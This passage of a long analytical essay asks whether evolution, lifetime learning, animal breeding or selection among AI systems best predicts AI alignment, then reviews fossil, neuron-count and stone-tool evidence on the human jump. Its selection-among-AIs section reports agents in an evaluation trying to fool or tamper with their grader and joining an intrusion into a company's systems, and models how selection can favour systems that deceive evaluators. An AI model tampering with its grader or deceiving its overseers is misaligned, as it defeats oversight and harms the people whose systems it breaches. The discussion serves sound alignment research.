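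0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%

If the conclusions were independent overall, the probability that both are false would be 0.44 × 0.44, or about 19%. But they share the assumption about evolution, so the true figure is

0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 28%

The probability that both are true also rises, from about 31% to 40%. Soares's forecast needs both a leap in ability and a failure of alignment, so the shared assumption makes it more likely than the product of their separate probabilities. Anyone who loses confidence in the assumption should also lower their estimates of both conclusions.

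The role of culture is one example. If accumulated knowledge explains most of the jump in human abilities, a sudden leap in a single AI system looks less likely. Culture also produced contraception and refined sugar, much faster than natural selection could adjust human drives. The mismatch between those drives and reproduction would then be due in large part to natural selection being slower than culture, and developers who keep retraining their systems may not lag as far behind. Evidence that human abilities grew gradually would also make a sudden leap in AI look less likely, and it would cast doubt on the late burst of change that, in Yudkowsky's account, broke many links between human drives and reproduction at once.

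## Comparisons proposed in place of natural selection

Many critics of the alignment argument accept that biology can teach us something about AI, but they draw the comparison differently. The standard version compares natural selection to the training run and the human brain to the trained network. Some critics instead compare AI training to the learning in one person's life or to animal breeding, and one compares the genome to a program's source code. Other researchers drop the analogy and model how selection would act among AI systems themselves. Each approach makes different facts relevant, and the predictions range from cautiously hopeful to grim.

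### Learning in one lifetime

Natural selection changes genes, and those genes build brains that then learn for decades from pleasure, pain and failed predictions. Pope treats this learning as the better counterpart of AI training:

| Human life | AI training |
|---|---|
| pleasure, pain and prediction errors | training score and prediction errors |
| changes in the brain's connections | changes in the network's parameters |
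| a person's surroundings and experiences | training data |
| an adult's values | the trained system's goals |

Under this comparison, a love of ice cream is unsurprising. A child eats some, enjoys it and wants more, so the brain has learned to value something that its reward system rewards. Genetic fitness was never part of that reward, and natural selection does not correct a brain that learns to value something else. Pope therefore thinks the mismatch between human values and fitness was easy to predict. To reproduce that mismatch, a developer would have to build a powerful learner whose training signal leaves out the intended goal, and then never supervise it.

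Pope also describes ancient and modern people as separate training runs, in which nearly identical systems learned from different data. People alive today have learned from modern surroundings since birth. The two groups behave differently, but Pope rejects the alignment argument's assumption that humans were trained in the ancestral environment and then went wrong when tested in the modern one.

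If Pope is right, a system's goals should depend mostly on its training data. He expects that training a model to act a certain way in one situation will make it act similarly in similar situations, while changes to its architecture will hardly affect its values. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicts that none of the advances would ruin any of the techniques, which researchers could test by checking all 88 pairs. He worries more about AI systems that repeatedly refine their own training data, because the long-term effects are harder to foresee.

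In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope adds that because ancestral humans had no ice cream, natural selection could not act against a taste for it, whereas developers can penalise behaviour they do not want. But penalties help only with behaviour that appears in training and that developers recognise as bad.

The claim that ancient and modern people are separate training runs is also too neat. A woman who was thirty when the contraceptive pill went on sale had already formed her desires without it. Her brain kept learning afterwards, as everyone's does, so no stage of a human life exactly matches a network whose parameters stay fixed while people use it. If ancient and modern people are separate training runs, they still show how much the values of one design can change when the data change, which is relevant because developers regularly train new systems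 on new data.

Lifetime learning also has a gap between the training signal and the learner's goals. Byrnes remarks in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that he doesn't want to take cocaine, although the brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. People come to want particular things that have rewarded them, and those things depend on the life they have led. So developers who knew the training signal exactly might still be unable to predict the goals it produced. Pope claims only that lifetime learning is more informative than evolution, which he considers a very low bar.

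### The genome as source code

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, starts with an AI that plays Pac-Man. One algorithm looks at the screen and chooses moves, and a second, the learning algorithm, edits the first to make it play better. In the standard comparison, the brain is the player and natural selection is the editor. Byrnes prefers to compare the genome with the code that a programmer writes before training starts:

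| Humans | The Pac-Man AI |
|---|---|
| genome | source code for training and running the player |
| learning within a lifetime | training |
| how an adult thinks and acts | the trained player |
| natural selection | at most, an automated search for a few settings |

Byrnes's reason was that people write learning algorithms. Researchers invented and understood all the well-known ones, and he expected the same of the algorithm behind human-level AI. A commenter objected that even people don't learn from books through the brain's basic learning rule alone. That rule builds an ability to learn from language, which speeds up later learning. Byrnes replied that every learning algorithm interacts with what it has already learned. Language models give the objection some support. They can learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt without any change to their parameters, so to that extent gradient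 descent has produced a learner, as natural selection did.

In 2025 Byrnes presented his comparison as a story in which a demigod named Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives the brain a powerful learning algorithm and adds innate drives, such as pain to discourage injury and a reward for sweet food that depends on hunger. She tests groups of humans in Africa, fixes what goes wrong, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, some people are taking Ozempic to suppress the hunger she gave them. Others sit indoors and explore imaginary landscapes in video games, or care intensely about the position of Jupiter.

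Ev stands for AI programmers, and her absence stands for a period in which AI systems work without detailed human approval. Unlike natural selection, she has intentions and some foresight, but her creations still surprise her because they keep inventing options that did not exist when she tested them. Many of these inventions, such as ice cream, television and virtual friends, satisfy the drives she gave her creations more directly than anything in the test environment did.

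Byrnes thinks the question of whether Ev should be disappointed has no answer. If future medicine replaced human DNA with a different molecule that resists cancer, Ev might be pleased or appalled, depending on whether she wanted her creatures to pass on DNA in particular or genetic information of any kind. Either aim would have led her to the same design. AI developers could similarly discover that they had never decided what they wanted in a situation nobody had imagined.

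The story is reassuring because developers can try to do better than Ev in three ways. She had no tools for looking inside minds, did not make fitness an explicit goal, and did not watch what happened. Humans might have departed from fitness largely because she was not supervising them, in which case their example is weak evidence about how a supervised learner would turn out.

It is worrying because testing before release cannot replace that supervision. Byrnes has seen a lot of human behaviour and can examine his own mind, yet he is radically uncertain about what humanity will do. An AI that keeps working out new ideas would be hard to predict for the same reason. He also thinks Ev would be even more shocked if she left for another 100,000 years and came back, so his concern does not depend on a single jump in ability.

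One good argument that supervision can work is that people usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one. An AI that had learned such preferences could apply them to actions far beyond human skill, and ask when it was unsure. Byrnes accepts that people can keep clarifying their wishes while they take part in nearly every step, as they do with a chatbot. He expects this to change once AI systems can judge and build on their own ideas, because they will no longer need people for those steps.

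A person who checks in every hour is closer to Ev than it sounds if many AI agents are working at once. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on one mathematical problem in September 2026. In one hour, 10,000 agents do more work than one agent does in a year of running continuously.

Ev's design was crude by the standards of current AI training, which weakens the comparison. One commenter noted that language models learn from court rulings, philosophy books and millions of personal anecdotes, while Ev's humans got a few basic desires. Another argued that DNA has room only for simple triggers such as sweetness, whereas training can tie an AI's motives to concepts, which apply to many more situations. Byrnes answered the first commenter that AI systems had not yet begun the kind of open-ended learning that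 worried him, so the good behaviour of existing models could not settle whether he was right. That reply is fair, but it makes his worry hard to test before such systems exist.

### Breeding for friendliness

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, suggests animal breeding as a better analogy for training than natural selection. He calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy, mainly because developers can deliberately shape what they train. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* adds that breeders control the environments their animals live in, much as developers choose the training text.

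| Animal breeding | AI training |
|---|---|
| breeder | developer |
| choice of which animals reproduce | training score |
| surroundings the breeder provides | training data and tasks |
| the animals' temperament | the trained system's goals |

Christiano thinks that if humans had been bred for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction, they would quite likely have both traits throughout the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might not break down until abilities were far beyond today's. He calls this conclusion tentative.

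Yudkowsky described Christiano's post as a solid contribution overall. A critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* later complained that the chapter on training and its online supplement don't answer the breeding argument. A MIRI staff member replied in a personal capacity and warned that Yudkowsky and Soares had probably not seen the reply. Tigers are bright orange, which does them little harm because their prey can hardly tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for their prey to see, but it didn't stop them from being conspicuous to anyone with better colour vision. Developers who select AIs for good behaviour might likewise get strange motives that they aren't checking for. Even dog breeders, who start with an animal they know well, have produced bulldogs and pugs that have trouble breathing.

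The critic answered that gradient descent tends to find simple functions that fit the training data, so even behaviour that developers fail to check is constrained. Training also allows far more precise instruction than breeding, since nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English. The staff member agreed that the tendency towards simplicity is real but thought it too weak to rely on. The critic saw the danger as developers not knowing which data to use so that the simplest behaviour that fits the data is the one they want. This seems a better account of the problem, because it gives researchers something to study besides the number of ways a system could be strange.

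A standard formula from breeding shows how much depends on the breeder's judgement:

R = h² × S

Here S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, h² is the heritability of the trait, and R is the gain in the next generation. Suppose judges rate people for friendliness, and the rating is the sum of real friendliness and skill at seeming friendly, which vary independently and by equal amounts. Parents who score 2 points above average will on average have 1 extra point of each. If both traits have a heritability of 0.5, the next generation gains half a point of each. After ten such generations, people would be much friendlier than their ancestors and also much better at misleading the judges. Christiano's argument therefore depends mostly on his condition that the breeding be careful.

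Byrnes's objection to the comparison with natural selection also applies to breeding, because a breeder changes genes and each animal still has to learn from scratch. Christiano's imagined breeding programme starts with humans, who are already capable of friendliness, whereas a network starts with random parameters and has to get any such capacity from its training data.

### Selection among AI systems

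AI systems may also undergo selection in the literal sense. Developers copy successful models, successors differ from their predecessors, and there is not enough computing power for all of them. Population genetics can then apply directly:

| Organisms | AI systems |
|---|---|
| reproduction | more copies in use, and the design of successors |
| inherited variation | differences in design and training |
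| food and territory | computing power, money and users |
| fitness | how much a lineage of systems grows |

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) observe that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and that cooperation evolves only under specific conditions. They think intelligent aliens would therefore probably share some human vices, including a hunger for power. Optimists reply that AI is different because it has another origin.

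Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes the optimists' case in detail. Living things have to keep feeding and repairing themselves or they die. They have therefore evolved internal substitutes for natural selection, such as a bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry before it is poisoned. The drive to gather resources and dominate rivals evolved for the same reason. A language model does not maintain itself, and it takes its goals from users. People keep the models that serve them well, so Heylighen expects AI systems to be submissive. The drawback is flattery, and he cites cases in which chatbots encouraged users in unhealthy beliefs, with results that included psychosis and suicide.

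Heylighen also rejects the claim that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent a reason to seek power. No agent can examine every possible consequence of its actions. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can unfold in about 4 × 10^88 ways. An agent must therefore rely on a sense of what is relevant, and language models get theirs from human writing, along with human values. He is confident that a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh.

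The arithmetic does not support such a strong conclusion. Chess programs beat every human player without examining all possible games. People can't trace every consequence either, but most notice that money helps with nearly any plan. Human writing also describes many people who schemed successfully.

A system can also do harm without a drive to dominate. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents aimed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When people select systems for usefulness, the systems have to look useful by whatever measure is applied, and one way to look useful is to tamper with the measurement.

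*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors. Humans decide how much computing power each AI gets for its descendants, and that amount is the AI's fitness. Average fitness does not have to rise, because an AI may design poor successors. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if that level is finite and every AI has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy that will only ever reproduce itself.

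He then supposes that fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and a contribution from deceiving human evaluators, and that successors inherit the two independently. Under the same conditions, both contributions rise to their highest reachable levels. A simpler case with exact copying shows why. Let every system have a basic fitness of 1, and let capability and deception each add 1. Four equally common types then have fitnesses of 1, 2, 2 and 3, and their shares of the population change as follows:

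| Generation | Neither | Capable only | Deceptive only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 25% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 10.4% | 10.4% | 78.9% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 96.6% |

Honest, capable systems nearly disappear even though they are just as capable as the ones that replace them. This happens only if deception brings a net gain. If evaluators catch deception often enough that deceivers lose computing power on average, selection works against it. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective performance on well-defined tasks. Systems might still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing by fooling people.

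Even a very good average may not be enough. If 99.9% of a million systems are safe, a thousand are not, and Harris notes that a single catastrophic system could outweigh all the benefits. His model leaves out communication between AI systems and their responses to human behaviour, so it can't show how deceivers and evaluators would adapt to each other.

Lo and Zhao ask when selection would favour AI systems that help people. In their model, some copies in a lineage use resources to help humans, and the rest use everything to replicate themselves. Copies in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can hit all of them at once. If people restore the helpful copies first, helpfulness makes the lineage more likely to recover from such a failure.

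In a simplified version, selfish copies triple in a normal period and helpful ones double. One period in ten brings a failure, after which people restore every helpful copy and no selfish ones. If a fraction f of the copies are helpful, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

0.9 × ln(3 − f) + 0.1 × ln(f)

which is highest when f is 0.3. A lineage with no helpful copies dies out at the first failure, and one with only helpful copies grows more slowly than it could. Selection therefore favours a lineage in which 30% of the copies are helpful. But if a quarter or more of the selfish copies also survive each failure, the best fraction falls to zero. That could happen because people misjudge which copies are helpful, or because the copies learn to restore themselves.

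Lo and Zhao find other ways the incentive can fail. A growing AI population can spread human help too thinly. Judging AI behaviour takes effort, but everyone shares the benefits, so people may stop doing it. Very strong penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply. Selection may also favour too little helpfulness for humans to survive. Heylighen's optimism therefore depends on people continuing to control what AI systems need and being able to recognise real help.

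### How to choose a comparison

The comparisons differ most in how much oversight they include. Natural selection has no overseer, Ev plans carefully and then leaves, and a breeder inspects every generation. Comparisons with closer oversight lead to more hopeful forecasts. Someone who chooses among them is therefore largely predicting how closely AI companies and governments will oversee AI development, which can't be inferred from biology.

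Defenders of the standard version sometimes argue that natural selection and gradient descent are mathematically alike. There is some truth in this. Harris derives a standard result, the Price equation, which says that without mutation the average of a trait changes each generation by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. When a population varies only a little, this is roughly

change in average = variance of the trait × slope of fitness / average fitness

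The population moves up the fitness gradient in small steps, as gradient descent moves down the error gradient. But the formula applies equally to breeding, and it doesn't distinguish between adjusting a genome that builds a learner and adjusting the learner itself.

A record of successful predictions would be a better reason for choosing a comparison. One critic of the evolution analogy pointed out that the brain has inspired several advances in AI, including convolutional networks, which process images, and experience replay, in which a system relearns from stored memories. The critic knew of no advance inspired by evolution. A defender listed parallels between evolution and AI. One was that networks often forget an old task when they learn a new one, as species lose traits that are useless in a new environment. The critic replied that finding parallels afterwards is much easier than predicting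 something new, and that even a little detailed knowledge of neural networks is a better guide than evolution.

Researchers can also test some of these disagreements directly. To examine Pope's claim about separate training runs, they could train a network in one environment, then move two identical copies to a second environment, fixing the parameters of the first copy and letting the other keep learning. They would train a third network from the start in the second environment. If only the first network pursues the wrong goal, then continued training matters more than the change of environment, and the modern human case is poor evidence about how a fixed network would behave. If all three pursue the wrong goal, the training signal is at fault, and neither continued learning nor a fresh start in the new environment is enough to correct it.

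## What fossils, stone tools and animal tests show about the human jump

The takeoff argument rests on the claims that human ability rose suddenly and that small changes in the brain were enough to raise it. Researchers can partly check both claims by studying surviving skulls and stone tools and by giving living apes many of the same tasks as children. The fossils fit a long, uneven growth in brain size much better than a single leap, but the evidence about ability is harder to interpret.

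### Whether brains grew gradually

The earliest hominins, members of the human lineage after its split from the chimpanzee lineage, had brains of about 350 millilitres. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the average in *Homo sapiens* reached about 1,500 millilitres late in the Old Stone Age, a fourfold increase in some seven million years. Palaeontologists disagree about whether brains grew gradually within each species or stayed much the same size within a species and grew in bursts when new ones formed. Bursts would suit the takeoff argument better, because a burst is compatible with one decisive change.

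Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tested these possibilities on 285 fossil individuals. They split the date of each skull into the average date of its species and the skull's distance from that average. If a species has an average date of 600,000 years ago, a skull from 500,000 years ago counts as 100,000 years later than average. After allowing for body mass, they found that later skulls were larger than earlier ones of the same species, as expected if brains grew within species. Neither the average date of a species nor the number of times its lineage had split predicted its brain size. Growth was also faster in the more recent species.

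The main weakness is that 184 of the 285 individuals had no estimate of body mass. The team filled the gaps with values drawn at random from a plausible range, and ran the analysis 1,000 times with different masses, dates and family trees. This makes the result less dependent on any one set of guesses, but it can't replace the missing data. An earlier analysis by Du and colleagues reached a similar result by another method. It attributed 64–88% of the growth to change within lineages, according to *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026).

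Gradual growth need not be steady. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, merged 14 earlier datasets into a series of 233 skulls and found two periods of growth:

| Million years ago | Brain volume |
|---|---|
| 3.2 to 2.0 | little change |
| 2.0 to 1.5 | growth |
| 1.5 to 0.7 | little change |
| 0.7 to 0.01 | growth |

The boundaries are uncertain by several hundred thousand years. Over the whole series, volume rose by about 52% per million years, or 0.001% per 25-year generation.

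The change from one generation to the next was usually much larger than that. Gingerich estimates a typical step of 0.15 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the ordinary spread of brain sizes within a population. Biologists find nearly the same median in field studies of living species. Brains grew by about 13 standard deviations in total, which would have taken fewer than 90 generations, or about 2,200 years, if every step had gone in the same direction. Most of the steps must therefore have cancelled out. Human brain growth required an unusually long push in one direction, not unusually fast evolution. Ben-Dor and Barkai make a similar point from a survey of 251 fossil series, in which sustained change in one direction was the best description of only 5%.

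Even the existence of a steady push is in dispute. Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, measured 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls, sorted them into eight groups and compared six models of change. For the main trend in braincase shape in our own lineage, random drift got 96% of the support and steady selection less than 4%. However, their method penalizes a model for each extra adjustable number, and steady selection needs one more than drift. With so few groups, the penalty is hard to overcome. The earliest group contained only two skulls, and when they left it out of the Neanderthal analysis, models of a burst of change and of a move towards an optimum did best. Hubbe and Harvati acknowledge that they may not have enough data to test the more complicated models.

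A weak push combined with large random changes could produce all these results. Suppose a trait changes at random by about 1 unit per step, with an average push of 0.01 units in one direction. After n steps the push has contributed 0.01 × n, while the random changes have typically contributed about √n:

| Steps | Contribution of the push | Typical random contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
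| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Over a short stretch the trait seems to wander, with pauses and reversals, but over a very long one the trend is obvious.

The growth looks more abrupt when researchers account for body size. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* compares hominin brains with the size expected for a primate of the same mass. The australopithecines, which came before our genus, fit the ordinary trend, and relative brain size starts to rise steeply when *Homo* appears about 2.5 million years ago. The rise still lasted more than two million years.

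Brain volume is also a poor guide to ability. *Homo floresiensis* was about a metre tall and lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago. Its brain was around 430 cubic centimetres, slightly smaller than a typical *Australopithecus* brain. It still made sophisticated tools, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

### What changed inside the brain

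The estimate that the human brain has 86 billion neurons comes from Azevedo and colleagues (2009), who studied four men's brains. They used a method developed by the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent. The method is to dissolve brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, count the nuclei in small samples, and use a stain to tell neurons from other cells. Textbooks had long given a figure of 100 billion, but none of the senior colleagues whom Herculano-Houzel and Lent informally asked in 2007 could cite a source for it.

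Herculano-Houzel concludes in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she explains that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large, because its neurons are also larger, whereas a primate brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times as large. Humans also don't have an unusual share of their neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer involved in most complex thought. The cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass but holds only 19% of its neurons, a fraction similar to that in other mammals.

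If she is right, humans did not need a new kind of brain to pull ahead of chimpanzees, which partly supports the first step of the takeoff argument. But having three times as many neurons is not a small change. Someone could argue that AI would gain as much from a threefold increase in size, and that developers can triple the size of a model far faster than evolution tripled a brain. Takeoff would then be fast in calendar time but not discontinuous, since hominins added neurons over millions of years, and on this account their ability should have risen as their neuron count did.

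Elephants are a problem for any theory that ranks species' intelligence by their total number of neurons. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of one African elephant, three times the human figure. They found 97.5% of them in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cortex held 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16.3 billion in a human cortex. The team concluded that intelligence depends on the number of neurons in the cortex rather than in the whole brain.

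Before this count, Herculano-Houzel had proposed that the total number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum best predicts ability. By that measure an elephant should be far cleverer than a human, so she had to narrow the theory to the cortex alone. The narrower theory is also in doubt, because in the same year another team, using a different counting method, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human number. Neuron counts may still explain much of the difference among primates, whose brains follow similar rules, but they aren't a general scale of intelligence on which AI systems can be placed.

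Hominin brains also changed shape. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reports new features of the frontal lobe after 1.7 million years ago and, in the Middle Pleistocene (roughly 770,000 to 130,000 years ago), others resembling those of *Homo sapiens*. These may be the kind of architectural differences that Hanson said would influence his view. But the inside of a fossil skull preserves only an impression of the brain's outer surface, so fossils can't show how much the wiring changed.

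Genetics offers the best support for the idea that a small change can have a large effect. The gene ARHGAP11B arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene, and a later change to a single letter of its DNA gave its protein a new function. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues put this human gene into marmosets (small monkeys), and the fetuses developed a larger, more folded cortex. The researchers ended the pregnancies before birth, so they could not test whether the animals would have been more intelligent.

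ARHGAP11B is also one of several genes that geneticists have linked to human brain growth. Others, such as NOTCH2NL and SRGAP2C, affect different processes, including how many neurons form and how they connect. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* proposes a more gradual mechanism, in which the brain grew as the genome acquired more copies of one DNA segment. In 2022 another team reported that a single amino acid change in the gene TKTL1, found in most living people but not in Neanderthals, increases the production of neurons. Critics soon pointed out that some people alive today carry the older version. On present evidence, the human brain resulted from many genetic changes over millions of years, some of which may have had a large effect on anatomy.

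### The same tests for apes and small children

In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared ability directly by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities or choosing a suitable tool. The social tasks involved copying a solution, following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do.

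| | Correct on physical tasks | Correct on social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | about a third |
| Orangutans | about 59% | about a third |

Herrmann and colleagues took this as support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis. It holds that humans have special skills for learning from other people and communicating with them, which appear early in childhood, rather than more intelligence of every kind from the start. Those skills give children access to what earlier generations worked out, which makes them better at physical problems too. If the extra intelligence were general, the children should have been ahead on both the physical and the social tests.

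Primatologists including Christophe Boesch and Frans de Waal objected that the conditions were unequal. The experimenters were human, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The children also had a parent nearby, while the apes worked through a barrier. These differences would have lowered the apes' scores most on the social tasks, which depend on reading the experimenter's behaviour.

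Age also complicates the comparison. Many of the apes were adults or nearly so, while the toddlers had years of brain growth ahead of them. A ten-year-old would easily outscore the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, but the study can't show how much of that later gain comes from culture rather than a maturing brain. The tasks also couldn't reveal a difference in more abstract reasoning, because they had to be easy enough for all three species. The results are good evidence that human toddlers are not ahead of chimpanzees in everything, but much weaker evidence that culture accounts for the rest of the gap.

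A review discussed in *Complexity and technological evolution* found the evidence for cumulative culture in chimpanzees, capuchins, macaques and crows inconclusive. Two 2024 studies have since strengthened the case for chimpanzees.

Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a box that released peanuts. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. In three months, none of them worked this out. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill. Chimpanzees can therefore learn from one another a skill they had failed to invent, although the experiment did not show them improving on it.

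The second study, by Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues, compared tool use and genetic links across wild chimpanzee populations. The most complex techniques, which use several tools in sequence, tended to occur in populations that past migration had connected. We would expect this pattern if migrating females brought techniques that others then built on, but it is only a correlation. If chimpanzees do have a little cumulative culture, its presence alone can't explain the human jump. A difference in how much humans passed on, or how accurately, must have mattered too.

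### Stone tools and the revolution that may not have happened

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, looked for the start of accumulation in the archaeological record. They counted the distinct steps needed to make each kind of stone tool. For comparison, they estimated how complex a tool can be without cumulative culture from the tools of other primates, the work of inexperienced toolmakers, and experiments in which stone was flaked at random. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the ranges:

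| Years ago | Steps to make a tool | Compared with no cumulative culture |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million | 1–6 | within the range |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 4–7 | slightly above it at most |
| after 600,000 | 5–18 | well above it at the top |

This is the clearest sign of a sharp change in the early record. The top of the range barely moved for more than two and a half million years, then more than doubled. But 600,000 years is about 24,000 generations, and the archaeological dates are too coarse to show whether the change began abruptly.

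The count has limits. It covers only stone tools, although hominins surely used wood and hide as well. The highest count also tends to rise as archaeologists study more sites, even if typical tools didn't change. And a better technique can have fewer steps than the one it replaces.

Other properties of tools changed at other times. Ben‐Dor and Barkai report that the length of cutting edge toolmakers got from a given weight of stone rose sharply until the Middle Palaeolithic, the period of the Neanderthals, and then levelled off. Stone blades kept getting smaller long after that, as people began to fit them into spears and other composite tools.

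The rise in tool complexity roughly coincides with Gingerich's second period of brain growth. This fits Henrich's feedback loop between culture and brain size, but it fits equally well with brains improving first, because neither the tools nor the fossils are dated precisely enough to show which change came first. Brains also grew between 2.0 and 1.5 million years ago, when the number of steps in toolmaking hardly rose. Hominins began making hand-axes in that period, so larger brains may have helped them in ways that counting steps doesn't capture.

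The long period of little change also bears on Pope's claim that losing what they learned held other animals back. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest that hominins forgot how to make stone tools. If hominins passed this knowledge on without a break for more than a million years and still added little to it, passing knowledge on was not enough by itself, as Kulveit and Byrnes argued. However, the early tools were simple enough for beginners to invent, so the continuous record may partly reflect repeated invention.

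Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, asked what kind of learning each of 103 Stone Age practices required. They concluded that hominins could explain things openly to one another, perhaps with gestures and some speech, by 600,000 years ago. They placed the tipping point for modern language between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. These dates depend on archaeologists' judgements about how hard each practice was to learn, and on which practices left traces.

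Many archaeologists once believed in a much later and more sudden change, a "human revolution" in Europe 50,000 to 40,000 years ago, when art, ornaments and finely made bone tools seemed to appear together. Richard Klein suggested that a genetic change in the brain caused it. Yudkowsky cited the same apparent change as evidence for a threshold.

Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks disputed the revolution in a 2000 review. They argued that people in Africa were making blades and bone tools, processing pigments and moving materials over long distances tens of thousands of years earlier. These practices appeared at different times and in widely separated places. The record in Europe looked sudden because people arrived there with practices that had come together gradually in Africa.

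Colagè and d'Errico's argument weakens the case for a late mutation, but it does not explain away every sharp rise in the record. Symbolic objects became much more common after 45,000 years ago, and they cite Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, who tested whether better preservation explains the increase and found that it does not. A practice can exist in a few places for a long time and then spread widely. Larger or better-connected populations could cause such a spread without any change in the brain.

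### Growth since the first humans

Hanson applied the idea of sudden change to the whole of human history in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a series of growth modes. Output doubles at a constant rate within each mode, until a faster one takes over:

| Mode | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
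| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

Farming sped up growth about 250-fold and industry about 140-fold. If another transition sped up growth by a factor in the same range, world output would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson treated this as only a weak suggestion, since the pattern contains just two transitions.

Estimates of early economic output are very uncertain. For most of prehistory, economists multiply a guess at the population by an income near subsistence. A widely used series compiled by the economist Michael Kremer has the population growing from 125,000 in one million BC to 4 million in 10,000 BC, which is five doublings, or one every 198,000 years. If the first figure were 500,000, there would be only three doublings, one every 330,000 years. Nobody can say which starting figure is closer, and a handful of such estimates can't show whether growth was steady between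 those dates.

The same data also fit a model without separate growth modes. In 2020 David Roodman of Open Philanthropy modelled the growth rate as rising with the size of the economy, with random good and bad periods. Growth then accelerates continuously, and the farming and industrial revolutions need not be separate jumps. The early data are too poor to rule out either model.

The takeoff argument depends more on the cause of these accelerations than on their shape. People took up farming and then industry with essentially the same brains, so changes in the brain can't explain the timing.

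### Why the choice of measure matters

The same lineage can look gradual or explosive depending on what one plots. Rough doubling times make the differences easy to compare:

| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | last 3.2 million years | 1.7 million years |
| Largest number of steps to make a stone tool | last 600,000 years | 440,000 years |
| Greatest distance people carried stone for tools | last 2 million years | 300,000 years |
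| Population | since 10,000 BC | 1,100 years |
| World output, in Hanson's model | industrial era | 6.3 years |

The third row uses Ben‐Dor and Barkai's estimate of a roughly hundredfold increase, which they compiled from separate studies in different regions. The graph's scale also matters, because on a linear axis anything that keeps doubling looks flat for a long time and then almost vertical, even if its growth rate never changes.

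Human power over the environment rose most dramatically. Humans and their livestock now make up about 96% of the mass of all mammals, according to a 2018 estimate by Yinon Bar-On and colleagues. Before farming, their share was tiny. People who say that humans suddenly left the other apes behind are often thinking of this power.

Each measure corresponds to something different in AI. Brain volume and neuron counts are most like network size, which developers choose before training and which is not itself an ability. Tool complexity reflects what a population has learned over many generations, so it is closer to the state of a whole field of technology. Population resembles the number of AI systems at work. World output and power over the environment correspond to the combined effect of those systems, which Christiano uses to define a slow takeoff.

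The takeoff argument is about a system's ability to solve problems across many fields. The closest human counterpart is an individual's performance on a wide range of tasks, and this is what the record has the least evidence about. Psychologists can test living humans and apes, but every species in between is extinct, so nobody can tell from the results whether individual ability rose steadily or jumped at some point.

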